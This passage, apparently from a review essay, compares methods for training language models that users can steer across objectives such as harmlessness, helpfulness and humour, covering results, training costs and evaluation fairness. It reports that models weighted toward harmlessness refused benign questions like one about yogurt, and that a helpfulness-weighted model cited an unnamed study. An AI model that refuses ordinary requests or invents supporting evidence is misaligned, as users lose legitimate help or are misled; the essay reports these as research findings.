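- **The adversary:** On HH-RLHF, it improved the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness at every point, but the range was no wider than with a fixed concentration of 5. For humour and helpfulness it made a much larger difference, and none of the three fixed distributions covered the front well.
- **The payoff:** Rescaling each reward by its known range, instead of comparing responses within a batch, produced similar fronts. Changing how sharply the comparison separates good responses from bad ones also made little difference.
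- **The learning rate:** MAESTRO had a better front than Bone Soups at all three learning rates tested, but the rate changed the length of both fronts.
- **The KL penalty:** Weakening the penalty in proportion to the number of objectives improved the results. A model that ignores the weighting sees only half of each reward when there are two objectives, so the same penalty holds it back twice as strongly as it does a single-objective model. The weaker penalty came with a higher limit on how far the model could move, which may explain part of the gain.

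The comparison with fixed distributions is the most direct evidence that the adversary helps, but it covers only three symmetric settings. It is also unclear why the adversary helps, since it should tend toward balanced weightings, where scores are lowest, and heavily balanced sampling collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues don't show how the concentrations changed during training, so the improvement could have come from concentrations that stayed close to 1 or from an adversary that favoured one objective.

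### Collapse that sampling didn't fix

When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, its front stayed collapsed across three learning rates, concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and two strengths of the KL penalty. Training for up to four passes improved the scores slightly but didn't spread them out. More training did spread the front in the original experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but they used a PaLM 2 model, and Lee and colleagues trained only adapters.

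Lee and colleagues suspect that the starting model's answers weren't varied enough for the weighting to change the preference labels. But in their own data, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked about 74% of pairs of the starting model's answers in opposite orders. If that also holds for two answers to the same question, the weighting would often have changed the label, and something else must have kept the front narrow.

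Merged models can collapse too. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the front of Bone Soups collapsed when each backbone gave its main objective a weight of 0.6, the value the original Bone Soups paper recommends. Lee and colleagues used 0.7 in their main comparison.

Sometimes a single model collapses because the rewards themselves allow little variation. On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO collapsed to a single point when one reward measured faithfulness and the other came from a general-purpose reward model. Separate MORLHF models spread out only slightly on the same pair of rewards, so no sampling scheme could have given users much control. Before concluding that sampling caused a collapse, a developer can train one model for each objective and check whether their scores differ.

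### The conflict over prompting

Lee and colleagues conclude that a prompted model can match separate models trained for each weighting, but the prompted baseline for LambdaMix had a narrow range. The table compares it with five separate models that Karouzos and Aletras trained using GRPO.

| Task | Model | Hypervolume: prompted | Separate | Spans: prompted | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.776 | 0.740 | 0.30, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.66 |
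| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.796 | 0.750 | 0.42, 1.21 | 0.57, 0.64 |
| Maths and formatting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.522 | 0.695 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.29, 0.20 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.572 | 0.817 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.39, 0.24 |
| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.003, 0.009 | 0.031, 0.117 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.353 | 0.441 | 0.029, 0.045 | 0.060, 0.135 |

The two papers partly agree about quality on the task most like Lee and colleagues' main test. On that task, the prompted model had a higher hypervolume than the separate models for both of these Qwen models, though it often had less range. Its mean weighted score was also higher, at 0.878 against 0.857 on the smaller Qwen model. The serious failures were on maths and rewriting, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

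The two prompted models also trained under very different conditions:

| | MAESTRO | Prompted baseline for LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Percentages at the start, with a description of each objective | Weights at the end, after labels such as "pku_harmlessness" |
| Weightings | A new one for each prompt, from a changing distribution | No separate description |
| Starting model | LLaMA-2-7B | Three Qwen models and Olmo 3 7B |
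| Algorithm | PPO, with four passes over each batch | GRPO, with one update per batch |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Training responses | About 30,000 on BeaverTails, plus a few thousand for the adversary | 32,000, with eight per prompt |

The number of responses is similar, so it can't explain much. The starting models probably don't explain the weak baseline either, since the Qwen models are newer and should follow written instructions better than LLaMA-2-7B.

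Prompt wording is a more likely cause. The label "ifeval_constraint" gives a model little information about what to do, and Lee and colleagues found that descriptions widened the range of behaviour even after training. The problem was worse in the rewriting task, where the standard prompt specified a "balanced operating point" at every setting, which contradicted any uneven weights that followed. On that task, the trained prompted version of Qwen3.5-9B had a slightly lower hypervolume than the untrained model.

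How weightings are sampled during training could also matter. Karouzos and Aletras trained LambdaMix on a cycle of four weightings, one per update. Two start even and move toward the extremes, passing 99% on one objective by about the 40th of 500 updates. The third stays even. After the early updates, only the fourth, a random draw that also moves toward the extremes, provides any other weightings. If the prompted baseline followed the same schedule, it was trained on few intermediate weightings, while MAESTRO's model was trained on thousands.

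The low learning rate partly explains the collapse. The separate models still learned in this setup, raising hypervolume on the maths task from 0.466 to as much as 0.695 on Qwen3.5-9B, but all 500 updates for each model trained it on a single weighting. The prompted model split the same number of updates among different weightings, and these updates partly cancel until it learns to use the numbers in its prompt. A version of LambdaMix with fixed, even reward weights reached 0.662 on the same task with almost no range, so much of the prompted model's deficit there came from learning less overall, and only part of it from poor steering.

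Neither paper tests the other's method, so there is no direct evidence that one works better. The available evidence suggests that the baseline for LambdaMix understates what prompting can do on helpfulness and harmlessness. Maths with formatting rules would be a better test of the remaining disagreement. The test would compare MAESTRO's wording and sampling with LambdaMix on the same Qwen model, with the learning rate tuned for each method.

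## What does each approach cost in training, storage and inference?

The main reason to accept a single model's risk of collapse is to save compute. The table compares the approaches for K objectives and N weightings of those objectives. A pass means running a network once to score the possible next tokens.

The table includes reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged and uses trained reward models to influence which tokens it generates. Karouzos and Aletras mention two such methods from 2025. GenARM uses a separate reward model for each objective, while PARM uses a single reward model that takes the weighting of the objectives as an input.

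| Route | Training runs | Stored parameters | Work per token | New weighting | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models (MORLHF, MODPO) | N | N models or adapters | 1 pass | 1 more run | A run for every weighting that includes it |
| Averaged parameters (Rewarded Soups) | K | K models or adapters | 1 pass | Average again | 1 more run |
| Routed adapters (HoE) | K, plus router training | K adapters, merged adapters and routers | 1 pass, plus routing | Blend the nearest experts | 1 more run, new merges and routers |
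| Mixed predictions (MOD) | K | K models or adapters | K passes | Change the coefficients | 1 more run |
| Weighting in the prompt (MAESTRO, MO-ODPO) | 1 | 1 model or adapter | 1 pass, with a longer prompt | Change the prompt | Retrain |
| Weighting in the parameters (CLP, Panacea, LambdaMix) | 1 | Shared parameters, plus K separate parts | 1 pass | Mix the parts again | Retrain |
| GenARM | K reward models | The policy and K reward models | 1 policy pass, K reward-model passes | Change the coefficients | 1 more reward model |
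| PARM | 1 reward model | The policy and 1 reward model | 1 policy pass, 1 reward-model pass | Change the input | Retrain the reward model |

If a separate model is trained for each set of weights, in steps of 0.1, going from two objectives to three takes 55 more runs, because the eleven existing models only suit people who put no weight on the new objective. An ordinary soup needs one more run. Bone Soups needs three, because each backbone trains on a mixture of all the objectives, so the old backbones have to be replaced. A conditioned model also has to be trained again, but if a single run is enough for three objectives, this takes about as much training as the ordinary soup's extra run.

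### Training time for two objectives

Lee and colleagues report the total training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, in hours on an 80 GB A100 graphics card. The last column divides each total by the time for one MORLHF run.

| Method | GPU hours | Equivalent MORLHF runs |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, eleven weightings | 101.94 | 11 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 2.2 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | 20.12 | 2.2 |
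| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 2.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 2.0 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 0.97 |

MAESTRO took 93 fewer hours than MORLHF, and more than 99% of that saving came from doing one run instead of eleven. Each MORLHF run took about 9.3 hours, as did each of the two Rewarded Soups runs, and MAESTRO's run was only 3% shorter. It isn't clear why MAESTRO's run wasn't longer than the others, since its adversary needs eight extra responses for every 64 that train the model.

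The saving therefore depends on how many weightings the developer would otherwise have trained. Compared with training five separate models, MAESTRO would have saved about 37 hours instead of 93. RiC's saving also depends on this number. The RiC paper reports that the method uses about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. In this comparison it used 20% of MORLHF's total, equivalent to slightly more than two MORLHF runs.

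Lee and colleagues attribute the higher totals for RiC and Panacea to extra training stages or epochs. They give only a lower bound for Bone Soups, perhaps because a developer also needs trial runs to choose each backbone's main weight. They give no figure for MO-ODPO, the prompted method most similar to their own.

### Responses generated and parameters stored

Karouzos and Aletras instead count completions, the responses that a model generates during training. The figures are for Qwen3.5-9B.

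| Method | Runs or stages | Completions | Stored adapter parameters | Weightings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Merging two adapters | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | any |
| Separate models | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

If a developer starts without single-objective adapters, HoE needs three times as many completions as LambdaMix. The number of completions is a rough guide to cost, because a refusal may take 20 tokens and a full answer 1,000. Two runs with the same number of completions can therefore take quite different amounts of time.

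Adapters take up little storage. LambdaMix adds about 0.15% to the size of the 9-billion-parameter base model, and the five separate adapters add 0.37%. Even 66 separate adapters would add only about 5%.

Storage matters much more when the developer trains whole models. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 66 copies would take 924 GB. For three objectives, the full version of CLP would take 42 GB. The attention-only version would take about 20 GB, assuming that attention layers make up a fifth of the model. The conditioned layers made up that share of the largest T5 model in Wang and colleagues' size comparison.

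### A projection to three objectives

Varying the weights on three objectives in steps of 0.1 gives 66 weightings. Training a separate MORLHF model for each, at 9.3 GPU hours a run, would take about 614 GPU hours. MODPO would take about 205 GPU hours if its claimed saving of two thirds per run held. Rewarded Soups would need three runs, or about 28 GPU hours. A conditioned model would need about 9 GPU hours if one run of the usual length were enough.

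That last condition is uncertain. BeaverTails has about 30,000 training prompts. If they are spread evenly, one pass gives about 2,700 responses per weighting with eleven weightings, but only about 450 with 66. Even 450 may be enough if what the model learns at one weighting carries over to its neighbours. Lee and colleagues list a single pass through the data for their PPO runs, and MAESTRO still covered a wider region than the soups and RiC with three objectives. But they don't compare it with separate models in the three-objective case, so the result doesn't show how much quality the model lost at each weighting.

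A model may also need a longer run to learn to use the weighting. On T5, prompting took about six times as many steps as CLP to become steerable. A conditioned run six times as long would take 56 hours, less than a tenth of the training time for 66 MORLHF models but twice that for the soup. Slow learning is therefore unlikely to make a prompted model take longer to train than separate models, but it could easily make it take longer than a soup.

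The 614-hour figure also depends on a developer training all 66 models. Steps of 0.2 would take 21 runs and about 195 hours, and an adaptive method such as PALM might need even fewer runs.

These figures exclude testing, which can require generating as many responses as training does. Karouzos and Aletras tested helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,354 prompts at eleven weightings, which took 14,894 responses, almost half as many as a training run. Testing the same prompts at 66 weightings would take about 89,000 responses, nearly three times as many as training. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, a run took 8 hours on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips, including about 3 hours of evaluation. Every approach needs testing, so including it would reduce the relative advantage of methods that need less compute for training.

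### Costs that move to inference

The developer pays for training once, but every reply requires inference. MOD reduces the number of training runs by running all the single-objective models for every token. Shi and colleagues' mixture of one 7-billion-parameter model and two 13-billion-parameter models uses 33 billion parameters per token, about 2.5 times as many as one of the larger models. The weights alone take about 66 GB at two bytes per parameter.

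Shi and colleagues suggest using low-rank adapters or spreading the models over several machines. With adapters, the server keeps only one copy of the base model in memory, but it still has to do a separate pass for each objective because each adapter changes the internal states that later layers work on. Running the models in parallel on several machines reduces the delay but not the total computation.

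Training two single-objective models for MOD takes nine fewer runs than training eleven MORLHF models, which would save about 83 hours in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. Those nine runs would have generated and scored about 270,000 responses and updated the model. With two objectives, MOD adds one extra pass per token, so it would take roughly 270,000 replies at least, and probably several times as many, to use up the saved time. A busy assistant could reach that number quickly. MOD makes more sense for a developer who serves few requests, or who wants to try out weightings before training a final model.

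Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses extra passes, but to change the strength of the KL penalty. The developer trains one model with the weakest penalty that anyone might want. During generation, DeRa mixes that model's logits with those of the starting model, and giving more weight to the starting model has the effect of a stronger penalty. Without DeRa, the developer would need a separate training run for each strength, or 55 runs for five strengths at each of eleven weightings.

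DeRa, a prediction-mixing method, must call two models for every token. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it took about twice as long as CLP to generate text. Combining DeRa with MOD would take K + 1 passes per token, one for each of the K objectives and one for the starting model.

The extra computation for reward-guided decoding depends on the size of the reward models. For a 70-billion-parameter policy serving three objectives with 7-billion-parameter reward models, GenARM would add about 30% to the computation per token and PARM about 10%. If the reward models were as large as the policy, GenARM would need four times the computation of the policy alone, and PARM twice. These are estimates from parameter counts, and real speed also depends on how well the server runs the models in parallel. Karouzos and Aletras didn't include either method in their experiments. LambdaMix avoids the extra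 computation because it uses reward models only during training.

Prompt conditioning adds the least work. MAESTRO's instructions for two objectives are under 60 words long. However, they begin with the percentage weight for each objective. A server that caches its work on a shared opening can reuse it only up to the point where requests differ, so requests with different weightings can't share the rest of the instructions. Putting the percentages after the descriptions of the objectives would let requests share those descriptions, but the developer would have to train the model with that order.

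### Is averaging parameters a one-time cost?

Wang and colleagues treat parameter averaging as a one-time step completed before generation starts. Gupta and colleagues object that users may send a different weighting with every query. They argue that averaging for each query becomes resource-intensive as objectives are added and weightings become finer, even with low-rank adapters. In their comparison of methods, they mark Rewarded Soups, CLP and MOD as more resource-intensive at inference, but not prompted methods.

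The averaging itself adds little to the work of generating a reply. A server reads all the model's parameters once to generate one token for one user. To average two complete models, it reads two sets of parameters and writes one, which moves about as much data as generating three tokens. For a 128-token reply, that adds a little over 2% to the data moved.

Serving many people at once is a bigger problem. A server normally processes requests together so that they share each reading of the parameters, but requests with different weightings need different averaged models and can't share. For 32 users with 32 weightings, the server would have to make some users wait or hold 32 averaged models, which take 448 GB in total at 7 billion parameters each. A similar problem arises in training. Wang and colleagues drew one weighting per batch instead of one per prompt because averaging once per batch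 was more efficient.

Adapters avoid most of this cost if the server keeps them separate from the base model. LambdaMix uses the same base model and adapters for everyone and changes only the weights for each user. The server can therefore process the hunter's and the teacher's requests together and multiply each adapter's output by that user's weights. The extra matrices are tiny compared with the base model, though small operations like these often run less efficiently than their size suggests. If a weighting stays fixed, the server can merge the adapters into the base model, as Karouzos and Aletras note, which removes the extra work.

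Wang and colleagues' description therefore fits a service where each customer chooses a weighting once and sends many requests. When weightings change from query to query, Gupta and colleagues' objection is strong for full copies of a model but much weaker for adapters. Neither team timed a server handling many weightings at once, a test that would settle the disagreement.

### Are the comparisons fair?

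Researchers differ in how they allocate training when comparing methods. Wang and colleagues matched the total number of training steps, so with two objectives each model in a soup got half as many steps as CLP, and with three it got a third as many. Gupta and colleagues also tried to keep the total similar across methods. Karouzos and Aletras gave every run the same number of completions, so their five separate models together got five times LambdaMix's budget. Lee and colleagues used a different total for each method, and every baseline in their cost table used at least twice as much GPU time as MAESTRO.

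These choices affect how to interpret a win. When LambdaMix or MAESTRO beats methods that used more compute, a larger training budget can't explain the win. When total compute is equal, a soup may do badly partly because each of its models stopped training early, and adding objectives makes this worse. Methods that make the same number of passes through the data can still use different amounts of compute. MO-ODPO generates two responses per prompt, while the simpler reinforcement learning used for some of its baselines often needs only one.

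Tuning can matter more than the budget. In all four studies, the researchers who proposed a method also set up its competitors. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea and MO-ODPO and chose the settings for each on separate validation data. This was more careful than the LambdaMix comparison, where most methods shared one learning rate. MAESTRO used the same hyperparameters as the soups, apart from the settings for its adversary.

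The GPU hours appear to leave out these searches. Lee and colleagues considered settings for MO-ODPO that make 18 combinations. If they tested every combination and each took as long as a MORLHF run, the search alone would take about 167 hours, more than the eleven MORLHF runs together. MAESTRO could save the most time on the search for a good concentration, since its adversary adjusts the concentration during training. Trying three fixed values would take about 28 hours instead of 9. But MAESTRO has its own settings, including the adversary's learning rate, which Lee and colleagues tripled for three objectives.

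The totals also seem to exclude the supervised fine-tuning that produces the shared starting model. MORLHF's total is almost exactly 5.5 times that of Rewarded Soups, as expected for eleven runs against two. The ratio would be lower if both totals included that fine-tuning. RiC begins with 20,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on responses labelled with their rewards, and its total probably includes them. The table may therefore overstate how much training RiC needs relative to the other methods.

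Training reward models also takes compute, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Karouzos and Aletras included it in their comparisons, because they used existing ones. If training the reward models added 10 GPU hours to each method, MORLHF would take about 6 times as many GPU hours as MAESTRO instead of 11, and Rewarded Soups would take 1.5 times as many instead of 2. Leaving out this compute also hides an advantage of merging or mixing models trained with DPO, which needs no reward models.

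Scoring responses during training can also take a lot of compute, because a conditioned model needs scores from every reward model, while a single-objective model needs them from only one. The difference is small with the GPT-2 reward models that Lee and colleagues used for harmlessness and helpfulness, which are themselves small. But in a setup like Wang and colleagues' largest test, where each reward model was nearly four times the size of the policy, one conditioned run could take noticeably more compute than one single-objective run with the same number of steps.

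## Do the gains hold for other judges, objectives and users?

Most comparisons so far score each method with the same reward models used to train it. A reward model's score reflects both real quality and error, and training raises both. Suppose quality and error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a method picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses. The chosen response will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that is quality, so a new scorer with unrelated errors would score it about 1.8 points above average.

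The ranking of methods would stay the same if scoring errors helped them all equally, but a method that optimises the scores harder may gain more. Errors can also exaggerate steerability. If the harmlessness scorer rewards needless refusals, a model that refuses more often as the harmlessness weight rises will seem more steerable than it is.

### Other judges

One remedy is to use a judge that took no part in training. In the summarisation test described earlier, full CLP had a higher win rate than the prompted model or the soup when Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the judge, so CLP's advantage doesn't depend entirely on errors in its own reward models. But automated judges make mistakes too. GPT-4 and crowdworkers disagreed about Jang and colleagues' merged models, so the choice of judge can change which method wins when the results are close.

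Lee and colleagues checked MAESTRO, their adversarially trained prompted model, by rescoring each method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The front for Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

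Lee and colleagues think RiC did badly because it learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models. That is plausible, although the other methods also trained directly on those scores. The results appear only as plots, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead MAESTRO kept. The check didn't cover humour or summarisation.

The new scorers also showed a flaw in the harmlessness reward model used for training. On HH-RLHF, when harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused even questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one penalised them. Every method's front got worse on both objectives at these weights.

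BeaverTails may have some of the same problem with needless refusals, although Lee and colleagues consider it the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and should be refused. The question about animals to hunt comes from BeaverTails, and MAESTRO refused it when all the weight was on harmlessness. A licensed hunter would probably see that refusal as needless.

### Other objectives

Since MAESTRO reads its objectives from the prompt, a developer can name new ones without retraining. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prefix, replacing harmlessness with humour. They also tried the reverse. In both cases the model traced most of a front for the new pair, and its scores covered four to five times the range of the starting model's scores on the same prompts.

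The paper concludes that MAESTRO learns to follow stated preferences in general, not just those it was trained on. The test supports a weaker conclusion, because helpfulness is in both pairs of objectives. The humour scorer also favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. A model that had only learned to explain less as the helpfulness weight fell could therefore raise its humour score without responding to the word "humour". Testing the same model on two new objectives, such as formality and reading level, would distinguish between these possibilities.

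### Changes nobody asked for

A front shows only the objectives that the researchers scored. If a model becomes more formal as its harmlessness weight rises, a plot of harmlessness against helpfulness won't show it. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of such side effects in a text-rewriting task.

Chang and colleagues describe each text by four numbers: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. They calculate all four with fixed rules, so the errors can't come from an unreliable judge. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word, and formality depends on the mix of parts of speech. They rescale each number to run from 0 to 1, so every text is a point in a four-dimensional goal space.

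Let z₀ be the original text's position, z* the position the user wants, and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. The test has three measures:

- **Steering error:** the distance between z* and ẑ.
- **Miscalibration:** the part of that error along the requested direction, divided by the distance the user asked for.
- **Orthogonality:** the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved. This measures side effects.

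Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and a user wants its difficulty raised to 0.8 with no change in formality. The model's rewrite scores 0.7 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality. Difficulty falls 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. The text moved a distance of 0.5, with a component of 0.4 at right angles to the request, so orthogonality is 0.8. The steering error is about 0.41.

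The main test used 64 source texts from news, Reddit posts, novels and film or television synopses, with 32 goals for each. Every goal changed three of the four qualities. The prompt described the changes in words, such as "slightly more formal" or "much shorter", and the scoring grouped the results into matching bands so that models weren't penalised for vague instructions. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly across the range of possible goals because ordinary chat data contain few unusual requests, such as making a text more formal but shorter.

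The models tested were GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini, Llama 3 to 3.3, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3. Models newer than these may do better, but within this group, the larger and newer models improved mainly on miscalibration. For Llama 3.1, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 at 8 billion parameters to 0.455 at 70 billion. Side effects remained large, with a median orthogonality of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. That model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked goal levels at random.

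Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so 0.718 means the typical rewrite was about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A random direction in four dimensions would typically give about 0.91.

Many of the side effects followed common patterns in writing. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text without mentioning formality, the model also made the text more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, but 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. A user with an unusual combination of preferences therefore gets less control.

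More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left severe side effects, even when they included an instruction to change nothing else. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four samples, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, slightly lower than the 0.429 for a single rewrite from GPT-4.1. The model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does, but finding them takes many attempts. Each doubling of the number of samples reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

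### What further training repaired

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler version of the task with only two qualities, difficulty and formality. Each training request changed just one of them. The table shows means on 64 new texts with 16 goals each, and lower means are better.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
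| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 samples, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by 60% and beat the best of 128 samples. Nearly all the improvement came from moving the text further in the requested direction. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

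That small rise in side effects is partly an artefact, because training stopped the model from copying the source text. Before training, it copied the text in 13.2% of cases. If each copy counts as having zero side effects, the model's other rewrites averaged about 0.169 before training, so side effects in genuine rewrites stayed about the same.

Training on miscalibration alone made side effects much worse, and training on side effects alone made miscalibration worse. This matters for multi-objective alignment because reward models score only the chosen objectives, and only the KL penalty discourages changes in other qualities during training.

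Training also made the model's performance more even across requests to change both qualities, although it hadn't seen such requests in training. Orthogonality worsened from 0.216 to 0.322 when the two changes usually go together in ordinary writing, and improved slightly from 0.330 to 0.317 when they don't. The gap closed almost entirely because the model got worse at the easier requests, though Chang and colleagues present it as a sign of more independent control.

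These experiments use ordinary instructions, not weightings, so they don't show how large the side effects would be in MAESTRO or LambdaMix. A developer could find out by measuring length, formality and factual accuracy at each weighting, along with the trained objectives.

### Spillover between values

Similar problems arise with activation steering. This method finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to some value, then adds a multiple of it during generation, without changing the model's parameters. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) used it to steer answers to climate questions toward four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward future generations.

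They found a direction for each value by comparing the model's activations when it answered as a persona with that value to its activations under a neutral prompt. The directions overlapped heavily, perhaps because every persona also makes the model more opinionated. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the methods they tried for finding directions gave overlaps of 0.70 to 0.85, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

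Suppose two directions have an overlap of 0.7 and a user wants only the first value. Adding one unit of the first direction also moves the model 0.7 units along the second. To cancel this, Pan and colleagues multiply the requested weights by the inverse of the matrix of overlaps. Here that means adding 1.96 units of the first direction and subtracting 1.37 units of the second, for a net movement of 1 unit along the first and 0 along the second.

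To measure the effect on the text, they asked DeepSeek-Chat whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasized a given value more. They define the net steering effect as the share of comparisons the steered answer wins on the requested value, minus its average share on the other three values. With 200 questions on Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points.

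Most of that gain came from weakening the other values. The correction raised the steered answer's share on the requested value only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while lowering its share on the others from 49.4% to 42.9%. A share of 50% means no change from the unsteered answer, so the uncorrected method hadn't raised the other values on average, and the corrected one weakened them. This improves the net effect, but someone who wants more accuracy without losing any discussion of justice might not consider it better control.

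The correction was more clearly useful with more values. With eight or ten, the uncorrected method raised the other values more than the requested one, for a net effect of about −3.5 points. The corrected method achieved 9.0 and 6.7 points, respectively. But gains were small on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where the method that did best on the 3-billion-parameter model rose only from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

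Instructing the smaller model to emphasise a value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected method's 14.0. The strength of the instruction varied by a factor of two depending on its wording, and the instruction did not include numerical weights. Combining the two approaches gave 27.7 points, so activation steering may be more useful alongside prompting than in place of it.

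Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4o repeat the judging, and its average results were close to DeepSeek's. The two judges agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the verdict on any single answer.

### Can users state a weighting?

Even a perfectly steerable model is of little use to people who don't know which weights to request. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, argue that users often struggle to choose weights, for example when asking for advice on a sensitive political topic. They don't test this with users, but there are good reasons to believe it. The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward models, which users never see. A large change in weight can also have no effect while a small one turns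 a refusal into a list, as the hunting example showed.

They solve this with a small network that reads the prompt and predicts a suitable weighting. To train it, they take responses that people preferred in existing comparisons and score each one with every reward model. They then use a softmax to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With a temperature of 1, a response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

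The method assumes that people preferred these responses because they struck a good balance, but a high score on an objective doesn't show that the objective mattered. A good answer about yogurt might score 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness because it contains nothing dangerous. The method would then put 88% of the weight on harmlessness for a question where safety isn't an issue. Multiplying one reward model's scores by a constant would also change the weights.

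Liu and colleagues tried the predictions in two systems. One of them, PRO-MORLHF, uses the predictions to weight the rewards during training and produces a model that doesn't let users set the weights. They trained it on four objectives from UltraFeedback and tested it on general benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge, so its scores don't come from the reward models used in training.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
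|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted weights (PRO-MORLHF) | 47.3% | 63.5% | 7.93 |
| Equal weights for every prompt (MORLHF) | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| One reward model (PPO) | 39.5% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.0% | 48.5% | 7.71 |

Predicted weights did much better than equal weights, but equal weights were a weak baseline, since that model did worse than one with no reward training on two of the three benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, predicted weights beat the strongest other method by only 1.5 points.

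PRO-WIC, the other system, writes the weights in the prompt. Users can set their own, and the network supplies a default for those who don't. At equal weights on the assistant task, it scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for RiC, which sampled its preferences at random during online training. RiC's prompt also contains target rewards instead of weights, so better sampling may not explain the whole difference.

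Liu and colleagues also present a theorem as proof that predicted weights beat fixed ones. It gives only a lower limit on how far each approach falls short of the ideal, and the shortfall could be large even if that limit is small. The theorem also assumes that every prompt has one correct weighting, which conflicts with the reason for offering steerable models. The hunter and the teacher ask the same question, so a network whose only input is the prompt gives them the same weights.

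### Learning the weights along with the model

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the weight-predicting network together with the language model. The network proposes weights for a prompt, the language model writes a response using them, and the reward models score the response. The language model then learns from the highest-scoring 70% of responses. The network learns to propose weights that make those responses more probable, and a second term in its training objective moves its weights toward ones calculated from the reward scores.

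The model also accepts weights from the user at test time. On Qwen3-4B, Meta-Aligner had a better front than RiC and Rewarded Soups for helpfulness against harmlessness and for helpfulness against humour. In summarisation with Qwen3-0.6B, it roughly matched Rewarded Soups on one pair of objectives. Xu and colleagues plot the fronts but give no tables of scores, so the size of these differences is unclear.

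Their ablation raises a doubt about Preference Orchestrator. When they took the training weights directly from reward scores, they got worse results than with random weights. Preference Orchestrator learns its weights from a similar calculation, yet Liu and colleagues found an improvement over random sampling. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models and training methods differ, but they leave open whether reward scores are a good basis for choosing weights.

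How Meta-Aligner uses the weights is also quite restrictive. It converts them into a vector and adds this to the model's internal state just before the final layer. For a given weighting, this changes the score of each possible next word by a fixed amount, regardless of the prompt or the position in the text. The weighting can make the model more likely to begin with "I'm sorry", but it can't directly make the model treat a question about poisons differently from one about cooking.

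In one published example, raising the helpfulness weight also made the answer seem more informative but perhaps less accurate, and neither of the two objectives measured accuracy. A user asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model agreed and cited an unnamed study that found musicians twice as likely to have affairs. With even weights, it replied that it didn't have enough evidence.

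Predicted weights are a reasonable default if users can override them. A service could also show someone two or three sample replies and infer the weighting from the one they choose. The hunter and the teacher would then get different answers without having to specify percentages.

### Letting users turn harmlessness off

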